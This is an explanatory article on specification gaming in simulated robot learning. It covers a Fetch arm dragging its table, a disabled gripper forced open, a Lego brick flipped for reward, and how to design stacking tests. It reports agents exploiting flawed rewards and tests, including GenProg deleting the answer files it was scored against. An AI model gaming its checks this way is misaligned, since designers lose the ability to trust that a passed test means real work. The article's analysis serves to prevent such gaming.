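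The Farama Foundation's current *Push* page specifies that the robot's base is always fixed at one point in the room, but not whether the table is fixed too. The version history begins at v1 and never mentions the table. It does record that before v3 the program did not properly reset the environment's internal state, and that before v4 the initial state did not match the documented one. If the table can move, a faulty reset could start the next episode with the table wherever the arm had left it.

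### Why the reward would pay for it

All the Fetch tasks use the sparse reward by default, according to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, which announced them. Dense variants have "Dense" in their names under the current naming scheme, so a run on plain FetchPush-v0 probably used the sparse reward. The trick therefore probably didn't come from reward shaping, which is what people usually suspect when a policy finds one. The dense reward would have been no safer, since it would have rewarded the arm for every centimetre the table carried the block towards the target.

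Both variants use global coordinates, which are measured from a fixed point in the room, and define the target in the same coordinates. If the table slides 12 cm to the right with the block on it, the block position used to compute the reward also shifts 12 cm to the right, even though the block has not moved relative to the table top.

The block would easily move with the table without slipping. To drag the table 12 cm in half a second, speeding up for the first half of the distance and slowing down for the second, the arm has to accelerate it at about 2 m/s². If the friction coefficient between the block and the table is 0.5, the block starts to slip only at about 4.9 m/s².

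Dragging the table could also be simpler than pushing the block. To push a block to the right, the gripper has to come down on the block's left side, and for a target in another direction it has to come down somewhere else. An arm that can drag the table can grip it anywhere and move it by the distance and direction from the block to the target. Suppose a push takes 20 steps to bring the block within tolerance and a drag takes 15. In a 50-step episode without discounting, the push then earns −20 and the drag earns −15, so better training would only make the arm drag the table more reliably.

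Relabelling would help the policy find this technique. The blocks and targets lie in a square 30 cm across, and a block 5 cm wide covers about 3 percent of it. An untrained gripper that comes down at random will hit the table much more often than the block. If the table can move, many of those hits also move the block, and relabelling counts each one as a successful attempt to move the block to where it ended up. The policy has no measurement of the table that would distinguish these attempts from ones that move the block directly. While the gripper drags the table, the block keeps the same position relative to the gripper, much as it would if the fingers were holding it.

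Whether moving the table counts as gaming depends on why the block had to reach the target. The Farama Foundation describes the task as moving the block "by pushing with its gripper", which rules out moving the table. But if a second robot were going to pick the block up at the target, moving the table would be clumsy but would work.

### Fix the table, measure from it, or charge for moving it

The simplest fix is to remove the table's joint, which stops the arm from dragging the table without changing the reward. Making the table very heavy is a weaker fix, because the arm can still move it if the simulator supplies enough force, and the reward doesn't penalize effort.

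Fixing the table in place has a drawback if the policy is meant for a real robot. A policy trained on an immovable table can lean on it with any amount of force, and it may do the same to a real table that slides or tips. This fix also can't be used when the surroundings are supposed to move, as with a tray or a drawer.

The designer could instead measure the positions of the block and the target from a corner of the table. If the arm drags the table with the block on it, the distance between block and target doesn't change, so the arm gets no reward for the drag. This also fixes the relabelled attempts. Measured from the table, the block ends where it started, so accidentally bumping the table no longer looks like a way to move the block.

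However, the target now moves with the table, so the arm can bring the target to the block. If it jerks the table to the left fast enough for the block to slip, the block stays roughly where it was in the room while the target moves underneath it. Lehman and colleagues describe a cruder version of this problem in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. In one set of experiments, GenProg scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, it and all its rivals received perfect scores.

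The arm would pass both measurements if it dragged the table slowly to the right with the block on it, then snapped the table back so quickly that the block stayed behind. Some factory conveyors move parts by shaking in this way.

| What the arm does to the table | Block reaches target, measured in the room | Block reaches target, measured on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Drags it slowly towards the target | Yes | No |
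| Jerks it the other way, under the block | No | Yes |
| Drags it slowly, then snaps it back | Yes | Yes |

Requiring both measurements to agree rules out a single large drag or a single large jerk, but it still allows smaller table movements. Each test has a tolerance of 5 cm, so the table can end up as much as 10 cm from where it began. If the target is 15 cm away, the arm could drag the table 8 cm, push the block another 10 cm across it, and pass both tests.

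The remaining option is to penalise the table's motion, but the penalty must be large enough. In the example above, the drag beats the push by 5 points and moves the table 12 cm. A penalty of 10 points per metre takes only 1.2 points off the drag's score, so the drag still wins. The push scores higher only if the penalty exceeds about 42 points per metre. At 50 points per metre, the drag scores −21 and the push −20. A policy that has already learned to drag would gain only 1 point by switching to the push, so training gives it little incentive to change.

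The problem is worse early in training. A policy that hasn't yet learned to push scores −50 if it leaves the table alone, and dragging the table improves its return by 35 points before the penalty. Cancelling that gain would take a penalty of about 290 points per metre. At that rate, an accidental bump of 1 cm loses nearly as many points as three steps without the block at the target, and the policy may learn to avoid both the table and the block on it. Arms in the early Fetch experiments learned to avoid the box for a similar reason.

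With goal relabelling, the designer also has to store the table's movement at every step, because the standard Fetch reward can be recomputed from two positions, neither of which is the table's. If the program recomputes the reward without the stored movement, the relabelled copies carry no penalty for moving the table, and half or more of the training data may still reinforce dragging it.

A penalty that starts only above a threshold does not penalize anything below it. On real pinball machines, for example, players may nudge the table, but they lose the ball if a shove is hard enough to trigger a "tilt". *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a pinball-playing agent, reported by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that brought the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers. It then nudged the simulated table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over the switch,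 without ever causing a tilt.

For a task like FetchPush, removing the joint is the best of these repairs, since nobody wants the table to move and removing the joint requires no tuning. When the surroundings have to be movable, measuring from the table and moderately penalizing its motion is probably better than doing either alone. The penalty should apply to the total distance the table travels, because a penalty on its final displacement would miss a table that snaps back.

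### A search that collects behaviours

The disabled gripper case comes from an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues, who used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects different behaviours instead of searching for a single best one. Lehman and colleagues describe the case in their collection.

In that experiment, Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage to its legs or motors. They described each way of walking by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and used these six numbers as the dimensions of a map. If each number is divided into five levels, for example, the map has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, one for each combination of levels.

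MAP-Elites stores at most one controller, the program that moves the robot, in each cell. The algorithm copies a stored controller, changes the copy at random, runs it in the simulator and uses its foot contacts to work out which cell it belongs to. If that cell is empty, the algorithm stores the new controller there. If the cell is occupied, it keeps whichever controller walks faster. After many rounds, the map contains a fast way of walking for many combinations of foot contacts, and a damaged robot can try them until one works.

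One cell required that none of the robot's six feet touch the ground. The team thought it impossible to fill, but the algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run, so any foot contact before the flip didn't count.

### The sweep that opened the gripper

Ecarlat and colleagues applied MAP-Elites to a robot arm with a small box on a table. They wanted a varied set of controllers that would move the box to as many places on the table as possible. With a working gripper, the search found some controllers that moved the box around, some that grasped it and some that threw it into a nearby basket.

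The researchers ran the search again with the gripper disabled so that it could not open or close. The search still found a way to grasp the box, though they had expected only clumsy pushes. Lehman and colleagues show the sequence in pictures. The arm starts with its gripper closed and pushes the box towards its own base. It then moves the gripper closer to the base and sweeps it fast across the table. The impact forces the fingers open around the box, which they then grip firmly. The arm can then carry the box to a broad range of positions.

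A calculation with invented numbers shows why the sweep had to be fast. Suppose a motor holds each finger shut with a force of 5 newtons, and the box weighs 100 grams. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a push of more than about half a newton makes the box slide away, so a slow push never builds up enough force to open the fingers. In a fast collision, the box's inertia provides the resistance. Opening both fingers by 2.5 cm each against the motors takes 0.25 joules, which is the kinetic energy of a 100-gram box in a collision at a little over 2 metres per second. A corner of the box also has to meet the gap between the fingertips, or the gripper will knock the box away.

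Once the box is inside, the same 5 newtons that kept the gripper shut press the fingers against it. Friction on the two fingers can then support up to 5 newtons, about five times the weight of the box. If the disabled gripper worked this way, that is probably why the grip was so firm. A stronger lock could backfire, because holding the fingers shut ten times as hard would raise the speed needed to force them open only about threefold but make the grip ten times as strong.

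MAP-Elites is well suited to finding such a trick. If the cells of its map were places on the table, as the experiment's goal suggests, the search would keep a controller that gripped the box by luck even once, provided it put the box somewhere no push had. Slightly altered copies of that controller would grip the box the same way but put it down elsewhere, and each could fill another empty cell. Reinforcement learning on average return might well have eliminated the same sweep, because it would fail whenever the box lay a centimetre out of place. Lehman and colleagues do not report how many attempts the search needed or how reliably the sweep worked, so the case does not show that forcing the gripper open was easy.

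### A constraint that nobody measured

The researchers wanted the box in many different places, and the arm put it there, so the sweep didn't exploit a flaw in the score. They disabled the gripper to constrain the robot's body, but no term in the score depended on whether the fingers stayed closed. Comparing the sweep's score with that of a push, which is normally a good way to find a faulty reward term, would only confirm that the search had done well.

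Lehman and colleagues therefore list the case under "unintended debugging", separately from their cases of misspecified fitness functions. It counts as specification gaming only in the broad sense that Krakovna and colleagues use, where the specification includes the simulated world. Even then, whether it counts depends on the purpose of the experiment. The sweep spoiled the result if the researchers wanted to know what an arm can do without grasping, but it was very useful if they wanted to know how a robot might cope with a broken gripper.

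In the case of the robot that walked on its elbows, the researchers also thought they had asked for something impossible. But that robot's constraint was one of the measurements that defined the map, and the robot obeyed it apart from the first moments, which were ignored. The gripper, by contrast, opened when it was supposed to stay shut. Measuring the gap between the fingers would have caught this, and the researchers could then have rejected every controller that opened them.

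The same check works for the Fetch pushing task, where the gripper is locked. The observation includes the finger displacements, so plotting them over an episode would show whether the lock holds during a hard collision. Removing the finger joints from the model would prevent the fingers from moving at all, just as removing a table's joint fixes the table in place.

### Reaching a target without the main motor

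An arm can also get around a restriction that its designers don't know about. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment by Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996), who evolved neural networks to move a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in mid-air. After the researchers modified their simulator, evolution took five times as long.

When they watched the arm, they found that the modification had introduced a bug that completely disabled its main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards targets far from its starting position. It still reached them by slowly turning its elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round slightly. It repeated this until it arrived.

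The bug had removed the motor's power but left the robot able to turn. The trick presumably relied on friction at the base, which can hold the robot still during a slow movement but not during a sudden one. Without friction, the base would swing one way and then back by the same amount, and the arm would make no net progress.

This arm reached the target, as the researchers had asked, so a table of final success rates might have looked normal. The only warning was the extra training time, whereas Krcah's toppling creatures had attracted attention because their scores were too good. An unexplained slowdown after a change to the simulator is therefore a good reason to play back some episodes, even if the policy eventually succeeds.

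Switching off a motor stops the policy from commanding a joint, but gravity, collisions and the momentum of other parts can still move it. Before training, a designer who needs a part to stay still can apply a large force to it in the simulator and see whether it moves. During training, the program can record the furthest the table moved and the widest the fingers opened in each episode. The final values aren't enough, because by the end of the episode the table may be back in place and the fingers closed again.

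## The Lego brick that was flipped instead of lifted

Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They mention the flip in half a sentence, as one of three failures they ran into while designing the reward. They published the final reward but not the faulty version, so we can only estimate how much reward each failure earned. The best-known account of the case, in DeepMind's 2020 essay, describes a different reward.

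### The arm and its reward

The group wanted to know whether a general-purpose learning algorithm could learn such a task with little enough practice to make training on real robots feasible. They built the task in MuJoCo and modelled the arm closely on their laboratory's Jaco arm, made by Kinova Robotics. It has 9 degrees of freedom, six in the arm and three in the fingers, and the policy sets the speed of each joint. The policy observes the joints' angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and where the bricks are relative to the pinch point, roughly where the fingertips would meet. An episode lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, or 7.5 seconds.

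The simplest reward was the sparse one, 1 for each step on which the bricks were stacked. When both bricks started on the table, the arm learned nothing from it, so the researchers added rewards for partial progress:

| Most advanced condition that holds | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.125, rising as the pinch point approaches the first brick |
| Pinch point inside an imaginary box around the first brick | 0.125 |
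| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the brick approaches its place on the second brick |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

At each step, the arm gets only the reward for the most advanced condition that holds, so an arm that has stacked the bricks gets 1 and nothing extra for having reached and lifted the first brick.

The sliding parts of the scale both use the expression 1 − tanh²(wd), where d is a distance and w is a constant that sets how fast the reward falls off. The expression equals 1 when the distance is zero and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The program multiplies it by 0.125 while the arm is reaching for the brick. Once the brick is up, the program multiplies it by 0.25 instead and adds the result to the basic 0.25.

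The last equation in the appendix must contain a misprint. For a lifted brick, it uses the distance from the brick to the pinch point, but the definition a few lines earlier and the table in the main text both use the distance to the stacking site. As printed, the equation would give an arm holding the brick firmly between its fingers nearly 0.5 per step anywhere in the room, with no incentive to carry it to the other brick.

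The grasping reward, in the third row of the table, tests the brick's height rather than whether the arm has grasped it. Popov and colleagues justify this by saying that a height of 3 cm is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Whether that is true depends on which point on the brick is measured. Even the appendix doesn't specify the point for this reward, though it gives one roughly in the centre of the brick for reaching and stacking.

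### What the arm was rewarded for

According to Popov and colleagues, the arm flipped the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward with the wrong reference point. They don't identify the point, but Krakovna and colleagues report that it was on the brick's bottom face, which lies on the table when the brick is upright and is on top when the brick is upside down.

Their essay misdescribes how the reward used that point. It says the arm was "rewarded for the height of the bottom face", which sounds as if a higher face earned more. When Krakovna and colleagues reposted the essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, in May 2020, a reader asked why the arm didn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, where the bottom face would have been even higher.

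The respondent said that the arm had received a fixed shaping reward for grasping whenever the bottom face was above 3 cm, and that stacking the brick upside down would have been a harder way to get the same amount. The respondent also conceded that the essay suggested a proportional reward and promised to correct it in a later version. That promise suggests the respondent was probably Krakovna, who had posted the essay there. As of July 2026, DeepMind's own copy still had the old wording.

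The fixed reward fits the paper much better than a proportional one. It matches the printed grasping reward in form and threshold. It also explains why the arm stopped at a flip, since under a proportional reward, holding the brick 30 cm above the table would have earned about 13 times as much as leaving it upside down.

The essay adds that the reward applied when "it", presumably the arm, was not touching the block. That condition would rule out any reward for holding the brick high in the air, but also any reward for grasping it, which was the purpose of the term. The printed reward doesn't depend on touch, and the reply doesn't mention the condition, so the condition is probably another inaccuracy in the essay.

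The two versions need different fixes. If the reward had been proportional to height, the arm would still have earned more for holding the brick higher, even if it never stacked it, after the reference point was moved to the brick's centre. With a fixed reward and a threshold, choosing a better reference point may be enough.

### Can a flipped Duplo brick reach 3 cm?

The reply can be checked against the measurements of a real brick. LEGO describes Duplo bricks as twice the size of its regular ones, and Brick Architect's *DUPLO (86 parts)* specifies that they are twice as large in all three dimensions. An unofficial reference page, *LEGO® brick dimensions*, lists a regular two-by-two brick as 15.8 mm wide and 9.6 mm high, and *How big is a LEGO® stud?* lists the studs on top as another 1.8 mm. A two-by-two Duplo brick is therefore about 3.2 cm wide and 1.9 cm high, plus studs of just under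 0.4 cm.

The following heights above the table, in centimetres, come from those dimensions:

| Position of the brick | Centre of the brick | Middle of its bottom face | Highest edge of its bottom face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside down on the table | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| On its side on the table | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Stacked on the second brick | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

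A complete flip raises the brick's bottom face to only 2.3 cm, 7 mm short of the 3 cm threshold. Even if the brick were tilted to balance on one corner, the middle of its bottom face would stay just under 3 cm.

The usual account must therefore be incomplete, because the dimensions alone don't explain the flip. The reference point may have been on an edge of the bottom face, which reaches 3.2 cm when the brick lies on its side, so half a flip would be enough. The simulated brick may also have been larger than a real one. Popov and colleagues do not give its size, but an increase of about a third would bring a fully flipped brick up to the threshold. A longer Duplo brick, with two rows of four studs, would be 6.4 cm long, and standing it on end would put the middle of its bottom face at 3.2 cm. Or the faulty version may have had a lower threshold than the printed one. A threshold of 2 cm,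 about the height of one brick, would fit a full flip, but 3 cm is the only figure in either the paper or the reply.

Of these explanations, the edge seems the simplest, though it isn't certain. It requires only a badly placed reference point, which the researchers reported.

The centre of the brick is a much safer reference point. For the shorter brick, it stays below 1.7 cm in every stable position on the table, well short of the 3 cm threshold. But the first brick can still pass the threshold without being held if it lies on its side on top of the second, where its centre is at least 3.5 cm up. The agent would then earn at least 0.25 per step for a grasp, and more because the brick is close to the stacking site.

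A designer can make this kind of check before training by listing the positions in which the object can come to rest, including on top of every other object in the scene, and the height of the reference point in each. Any position above the threshold will earn the reward without a grasp.

### What the flip was worth

The faulty reward was never published, so the returns must be estimated from the printed one. This estimate assumes that the faulty version also gave 0.25 per step for a "grasped" brick and 1 for a finished stack. It leaves out the reaching reward, the distance terms and any discounting.

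An arm that flips the brick at step 30 gets 0.25 on each of the remaining 120 steps, for a return of 30. An arm that lifts the brick at step 30 and holds it until the end gets the same return. An arm that lifts the brick at step 30 and stacks it at step 60 gets 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 for the time in the air and 90 for the time the bricks are stacked, for a return of 97.5.

So the flip probably earned far less than the best policy under this reward. Without a finished stack, an arm can earn at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 in an episode, or 75 with the distance terms included. An arm that reliably stacks the bricks within the first half of the episode earns more than that, so no trick with the grasping reward could have been the best policy.

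Although these shaping rewards are not potential-based, the best policy still stacks the bricks. The flip is therefore one of the cases that are partly gaming and partly a learning failure.

Training probably produced the flip because it was easy to find. An arm moving around a brick will sometimes tip it over by accident, but to lift the brick it has to place its fingers on both sides and close them. Once the arm has found the flip, learning to lift brings no improvement, since a lifted brick earns the same 0.25. If the flip is quicker, lifting slightly lowers the return. A flip at step 15 gives a return of 33.75, compared with 30 for a lift at step 30.

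Flipping the brick also makes the stacking reward harder to discover. An arm holding a brick in the air while still moving somewhat at random may occasionally lower it onto the other brick and discover the reward of 1 per step. An arm with an upside-down brick on the table first has to give up its 0.25 per step, turn the brick over and pick it up. The grasping reward was supposed to mark the halfway point of the task, but it did so only if the arm was holding the brick.

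The same mistake would have been worse in the simpler task that Popov and colleagues call Grasp, where lifting the brick is the whole task and earns 1 per step. A flip at step 15 would return 135, more than the 120 for a lift at step 30. Better training would make the flip more reliable in Grasp, but in the stacking task it should eventually replace the flip with a stack.

The researchers plotted the average return during training, on a scale where anything above 100 meant that a policy reliably stacked the bricks. A policy stuck at 30 would look half-trained on this plot, whether it had lifted the brick into the air or flipped it upside down on the table. The researchers included the flip in their video, where the difference is easy to see.

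### A grip that doesn't suit the stack

The second failure was a grasp that let the arm lift the brick but not stack it. Popov and colleagues attribute it to the reaching and grasping rewards without further detail, but the formulas suggest how it could happen. The reaching reward depends on the distance between the pinch point and the brick, and the grasping reward on the brick's height. Neither depends on which sides of the brick the fingers touch, how the brick is tilted, or whether a finger covers the underside that has to fit onto the other brick.

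All grips that lift the brick therefore earn the same reward per step, and the fastest one earns the most in total. Suppose the arm can lift the brick at step 25 with an awkward grip and at step 30 with a good one. Until it can stack, the awkward grip returns 31.25 and the good one 30. Only the reward for stacking favours the good grip, and the arm won't collect that reward until it has changed its grip.

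By then the change is hard, because an arm that has practised one grip for thousands of episodes has to get worse at lifting before it can get better at stacking. The hand in *ADEPT* that held its peg from below had the same problem, and further training on the whole task fixed it. Popov and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by starting some episodes with the brick already in a suitable grip.

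### Why an arm might never put the brick down

In the third failure, the arm lifted the brick and never stacked it. Popov and colleagues explain that the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. This could happen if the program measures the height of the brick's bottom face. The grasping reward would then end when that face drops below 3 cm, but the brick's dimensions put it only 1.9 cm above the table in a finished stack. Over the last centimetre or so, the brick would be too low to count as grasped and might still be too high to count as stacked.

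Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 90 steps left, and that lowering and fitting it takes 10 steps without any reward. If the arm keeps holding the brick, it earns 90 × 0.25 = 22.5. If it tries to stack the brick and succeeds with probability p, it earns 1 on each of the last 80 steps, for an average of 80p. A failed attempt earns nothing. Trying is better only if

80p > 22.5, or p > 0.28.

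An arm that has just learned to lift will probably succeed in far fewer than 28 percent of its attempts to stack, so training will push it towards holding the brick still. It then won't get the practice that would raise its success rate. As with the flip, the best policy is to stack the bricks, but a half-trained arm loses reward when it starts trying to.

Discounting makes this worse, because the reward for holding the brick arrives immediately and the reward for stacking arrives ten steps later. With a discount factor γ, the condition becomes

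p > 0.25 × (1 − γ⁹⁰) / (γ¹⁰ − γ⁹⁰).

The required chance of success is 0.30 for γ = 0.99, 0.42 for γ = 0.95, and 0.72 for γ = 0.9. When γ is about 0.87 or below, even an arm that never misses does better by holding the brick. Popov and colleagues do not report their discount factor, but values near 0.99 are common in work of this kind, and at that level the effect is small.

Suppose the gap were closed, so that the grasping reward continued until the bricks were stacked. Holding the brick and trying to stack it would then earn the same for the first 10 steps. On each of the last 80, holding would earn 0.25 and trying would earn p on average, so the arm should try whenever p exceeds 0.25, whatever the discount factor. With little discounting, closing the gap therefore lowers the required chance of success only from 0.28 to 0.25. Most of the obstacle is the reward the arm risks by moving a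 brick it already holds, and the gap becomes a serious problem in itself only if the arm discounts heavily.

These figures apply when the arm can't pick the brick up again after a failed attempt. If it can, a failure loses less reward, and trying becomes worthwhile sooner.

A designer can lower the chance of success needed to make stacking worthwhile. Raising the reward for a finished stack from 1 to 2 halves this threshold to 0.14. Giving the grasping reward only once, when the brick first rises, removes the threshold, because holding the brick then earns nothing more and any chance of stacking is worth taking. However, the program then has to record whether it has already given the reward.

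Measuring the centre of the brick instead of its bottom face would also help here. The centre is 2.9 cm up in a finished stack, so the grasping reward would continue until the last millimetre, which the tolerance of the stacking test would probably cover. The researchers don't say whether they moved the reference point to the centre, but if they did, that one change may have fixed both the flip and most of the gap.

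The distance terms in the final reward have the opposite effect. An arm that holds the brick close to its place on the second brick can earn almost 0.5 per step, or almost 45 over 90 steps. If lowering the brick and failing both earned nothing, the arm would need a success rate above 0.56 for trying to be worthwhile. But an arm whose fingers stay near the brick after losing it still gets the reaching reward of 0.125 per step, which lowers the required rate to about 0.48, still well above 0.28.

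Yet this was the reward that worked, probably because the distance term also raises p. An arm rewarded for any grasp may hold the brick anywhere, and a random movement from there will almost never produce a stack. The distance term brings the brick close to its place, where even an unskilled arm will often stack it with a small movement.

### Four rewards and three kinds of start

Popov and colleagues compared four versions of the reward on the full task, each adding to the one before. They trained 10 policies with different random initial parameters for each condition. They also varied the starting states, and in one variant some episodes began with the brick already in the hand, as in the early Fetch experiments.

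| Reward | Every episode starts with both bricks on the table | Some episodes start with the brick in the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | No learning | No learning |
| Stacking and grasping | Learns to grasp, very slowly | Some policies stack |
| Stacking, grasping and reaching | Learns to grasp sooner but gets no further | Better than with table starts alone |
| All of these and the distance terms | Stacks | Stacks, after less training and more reliably |

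The left column shows how few workable options the researchers had. With fewer reward terms the arm learned too little, but the terms that helped it learn also led to the three failures. For instance, adding the reaching reward got the arm to grasp much sooner, but it got stuck there, as one would expect from the calculation above.

Starting episodes with the brick in the hand lessens all three failures without changing the reward. The brick is already more than 3 cm up, so flipping it earns nothing extra, and it is already in a grip that allows stacking. The arm also gets far more practice at lowering the brick, which raises its chance of success. Training still needs some episodes that start from the table, and in those the arm can still earn the reward by flipping the brick.

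In the third kind of start, a previously trained policy performed the first part of the task. For each episode, the program drew a random number of steps, up to the number normally needed to finish, and ran the old policy for that many steps before handing control to the policy being trained. The new policy could take over at any point from near the beginning of the task to when the brick was almost in place. These training episodes lasted 50 steps, though the tests still lasted 150.

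With these starts, the sparse reward was enough. All the policies learned to stack the bricks within a total of a million steps, which would take 16 real robots less than an hour. With the full set of shaping rewards and every episode starting from the table, the arm needed up to ten million steps, or nearly nine hours on the same robots.

The sparse reward also removes the incentives behind all three failures. A flipped brick earns nothing, and neither does a brick in an awkward grip or one that the arm holds in the air until time runs out. But the method needs starting states, which in this experiment came from a policy that could already stack bricks. That policy presumably learned from a shaped reward, since training with the sparse reward had failed when the bricks started on the table. A good shaping reward may therefore still have been needed, only at an earlier stage. The researchers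 note that a human demonstrator could provide the starting states instead, which would avoid the shaping reward.

The final test ran trained policies from 1,000 random starts for each task. The arm grasped the brick in 99.2 percent of trials, stacked a brick already in its hand in 98.2 percent, and completed the full task in 95.5 percent. If grasping and stacking failed independently at these rates, the arm would have completed the full task in about 97.4 percent of trials. The small difference may come from having less time left to stack, or from an occasional grasp that is good enough to lift the brick but not to place it.

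If the program counted successful grasps with the same height test that it used for the reward, the 99.2 percent could include flips, because a poor reference point would have made the test count them as grasps. The 95.5 percent doesn't have this weakness, because the test for a finished stack ignores the height above the table and compares the position of the first brick's centre with that of the second brick.

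## What a test for a finished stack must check

Popov and colleagues' test for a finished stack compares the positions of the two bricks' centres, so a brick that the arm is still gripping can pass it. A designer can look for such gaps before training by adding conditions to the test one at a time and checking after each whether a state that isn't a stack can still pass.

### Two cubes, one condition at a time

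Suppose the task is to stack a red cube on a blue one, and both are 4 cm wide. In a finished stack, the red cube's centre is 6 cm above the table, which is the blue cube's height plus half the red cube's. If the program only checks that the centre is within 1 cm of this height, the arm can pass by holding the red cube in the air at that height, away from the blue one.

The test can also require horizontal alignment, say less than 3 cm between the two centres as seen from above. The arm then has to bring the red cube over the blue one, but can still hold it there with a gap of up to 1 cm between the cubes.

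Requiring the cubes to touch rules out hovering, but the arm can still pass the test by pressing the red cube onto the blue one without opening its fingers. If the red cube is too far to one side, the grip may be the only thing keeping it up.

So the program should also check that the robot isn't touching the red cube. Even then, a program that tests a single step may record a success just after release, before an unstable cube has fallen. If the red cube's centre is 2.5 cm to the side of the blue cube's, it is half a centimetre beyond the blue cube's edge, and the red cube will fall. But it still meets all four conditions at the instant the fingers let go. A rigid cube pivoting on that edge takes 0.12 seconds, or three steps at 25 steps per second, to tilt by about 40 degrees. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021) counts a stack only if it is there at the end of the episode,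 to exclude stacks that form by accident and then fall apart.

A stricter remedy is to require the red cube to stay still, for example by moving less than 1 mm over ten steps (0.4 seconds). By the same calculation, this test rejects any cube whose centre is more than a few thousandths of a millimetre beyond the edge. Checking the cube's speed at one step would not work, because a toppling cube starts from rest. The other conditions also have to hold on all ten steps, or the arm could hold the cube still for nine and let go on the tenth.

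A third cube can defeat even this test. If a green cube stands against the blue one, the red cube can lie across both. With its centre 2.5 cm from the blue cube's, the red cube meets every condition so far, but it would fall without the green cube. The program should require that the red cube touches nothing except the blue one. It should also require that the robot isn't touching the blue cube, since the robot might be holding that cube steady.

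A test for stacked Lego bricks must check which way up they are, which doesn't matter for plain cubes. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest two conditions besides the height of the red brick's bottom face: its top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top face of the blue brick. Comparing only the heights of the red brick's two faces rejects the flipped brick but accepts any tilt of less than 90 degrees, so a limit on the tilt, such as 5 degrees, is safer. A brick twisted by 45 degrees about the vertical can have level faces and aligned centres even though the studs don't fit. A Duplo brick in that position sits on top of the studs, nearly 4 mm too high, so a height tolerance of 2 mm would catch it. Neither suggested condition requires the arm to let go of the brick.

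Only some of these states are known from trained policies:

| State that passes | Condition that rejects it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Object held in the air | Alignment | Learned under Popov and colleagues' grasping reward |
| Brick turned upside down | Orientation | Learned under a faulty version of that reward |
| Red cube held just above the blue one | Contact | Possible from the geometry |
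| Red cube pressed onto the blue one | Release | Possible; Lee and colleagues guard against it |
| Red cube released and about to topple | Stillness | Lee and colleagues mention accidental cases, not a learned trick |
| Red cube lying across two others | No contact with other objects | Possible from the geometry |

### What two published tests leave out

The stacking task in panda-gym, by Gallouédec and colleagues, gives one cube a target on the table and a second cube a target directly above it. The arm succeeds when the cubes are within 5 cm of their targets. An episode lasts 100 steps, or four seconds.

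The paper doesn't give the size of the cubes. If they are 4 cm wide, the arm can succeed without lifting anything, by pushing the two cubes together on the table so that the target lies midway between them. Each cube's centre is then 2 cm to the side of where it should be. The cube that belongs on top is also 4 cm too low, so its total error is √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 cm. Both cubes are within the tolerance.

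The program may instead apply the tolerance to one combined distance, as the dense variant of the task does. Its reward is −√(d₁² + d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two cubes from their targets. For the cubes side by side, the combined distance is √(2² + 2² + 4²) ≈ 4.9 cm, so they still pass, 1 mm inside the 5 cm tolerance. A perfect stack 4 cm from the target fails, because its combined distance is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 cm.

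Any tolerance smaller than the 4 cm between the two targets would reject cubes lying side by side, but the arm could still pass by holding the upper cube in place. In Gallouédec and colleagues' experiments, the policies learned neither to stack the cubes nor to use a shortcut. With three learning algorithms, the success rate was still close to zero after 1.6 million time steps.

Lee and colleagues needed a test that would also work on a real robot. Their arm has 20 seconds, or 400 steps, to put a red object on a blue one while a green one gets in the way. The objects are 3D-printed in more than a hundred shapes, some with slanted sides and some that roll. The researchers remark that a stack is surprisingly hard to define for so many shapes, even though everyone knows what one looks like.

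On the real robot, cameras estimate the centre of each object from its colour. The program does not measure the objects' orientation or whether they are touching, so it relies on the two centres and on whether the gripper is fully open. It sets no upper limit on the red object's height, because one red object is 15 cm long and its centre is high when it stands on end. In simulation, the program has data on which bodies are touching, so it can use looser distance limits and drop the gripper check.

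| Condition | Gallouédec and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, real robot | Lee and colleagues, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Within 5 cm of the target, combined with sideways error | More than 2.5 cm above the blue object | At least 2 cm above the blue object |
| Horizontal alignment | Only through the two targets | Less than 3 cm | At most 5 cm |
| Contact | Not checked | Not checked | Red object touches the blue one |
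| Release | Not checked | Gripper fully open | Red object touches neither robot nor basket |
| Stillness | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Orientation | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The real-robot test does not require the object to be still, but the gripper's slowness probably rules out some moving objects. At their nominal top speed of 150 mm per second, the fingers need about 0.2 seconds to go from the sides of a 4 cm cube to almost fully open. A cube dropped from a height of 10 cm lands in 0.14 seconds, and one released half a centimetre beyond the edge is falling off by the time the fingers are open. In simulation, the red object only has to be clear of the robot, which happens as soon as the fingers part, so a badly placed object can pass the test for a few steps.

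A test that checks the stack only at the end of the episode is hard to exploit, because the arm would have to let go just before the last step and the policy's observations don't include the elapsed time.

Both versions also reject some good stacks. In one of the five combinations used for the final tests, the red object can rest securely near the edge of a wider blue one, but both versions count this as a failure if the centres are too far apart. The best policy usually centred the red object, but Lee and colleagues saw no attempt to correct the occasional off-centre placement.

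For training in simulation, the researchers used a shaped reward with five stages: grasping, lifting, hovering, stacking and leaving. An arm that holds the red object in its place on the blue one earns 0.8 per step. To earn the full 1, it has to let go and raise the gripper about 10 cm above the red object. They added this last stage to force the arm to let go, but don't say whether they had seen a policy keep hold of the object, as the arm in the Lego experiments did.

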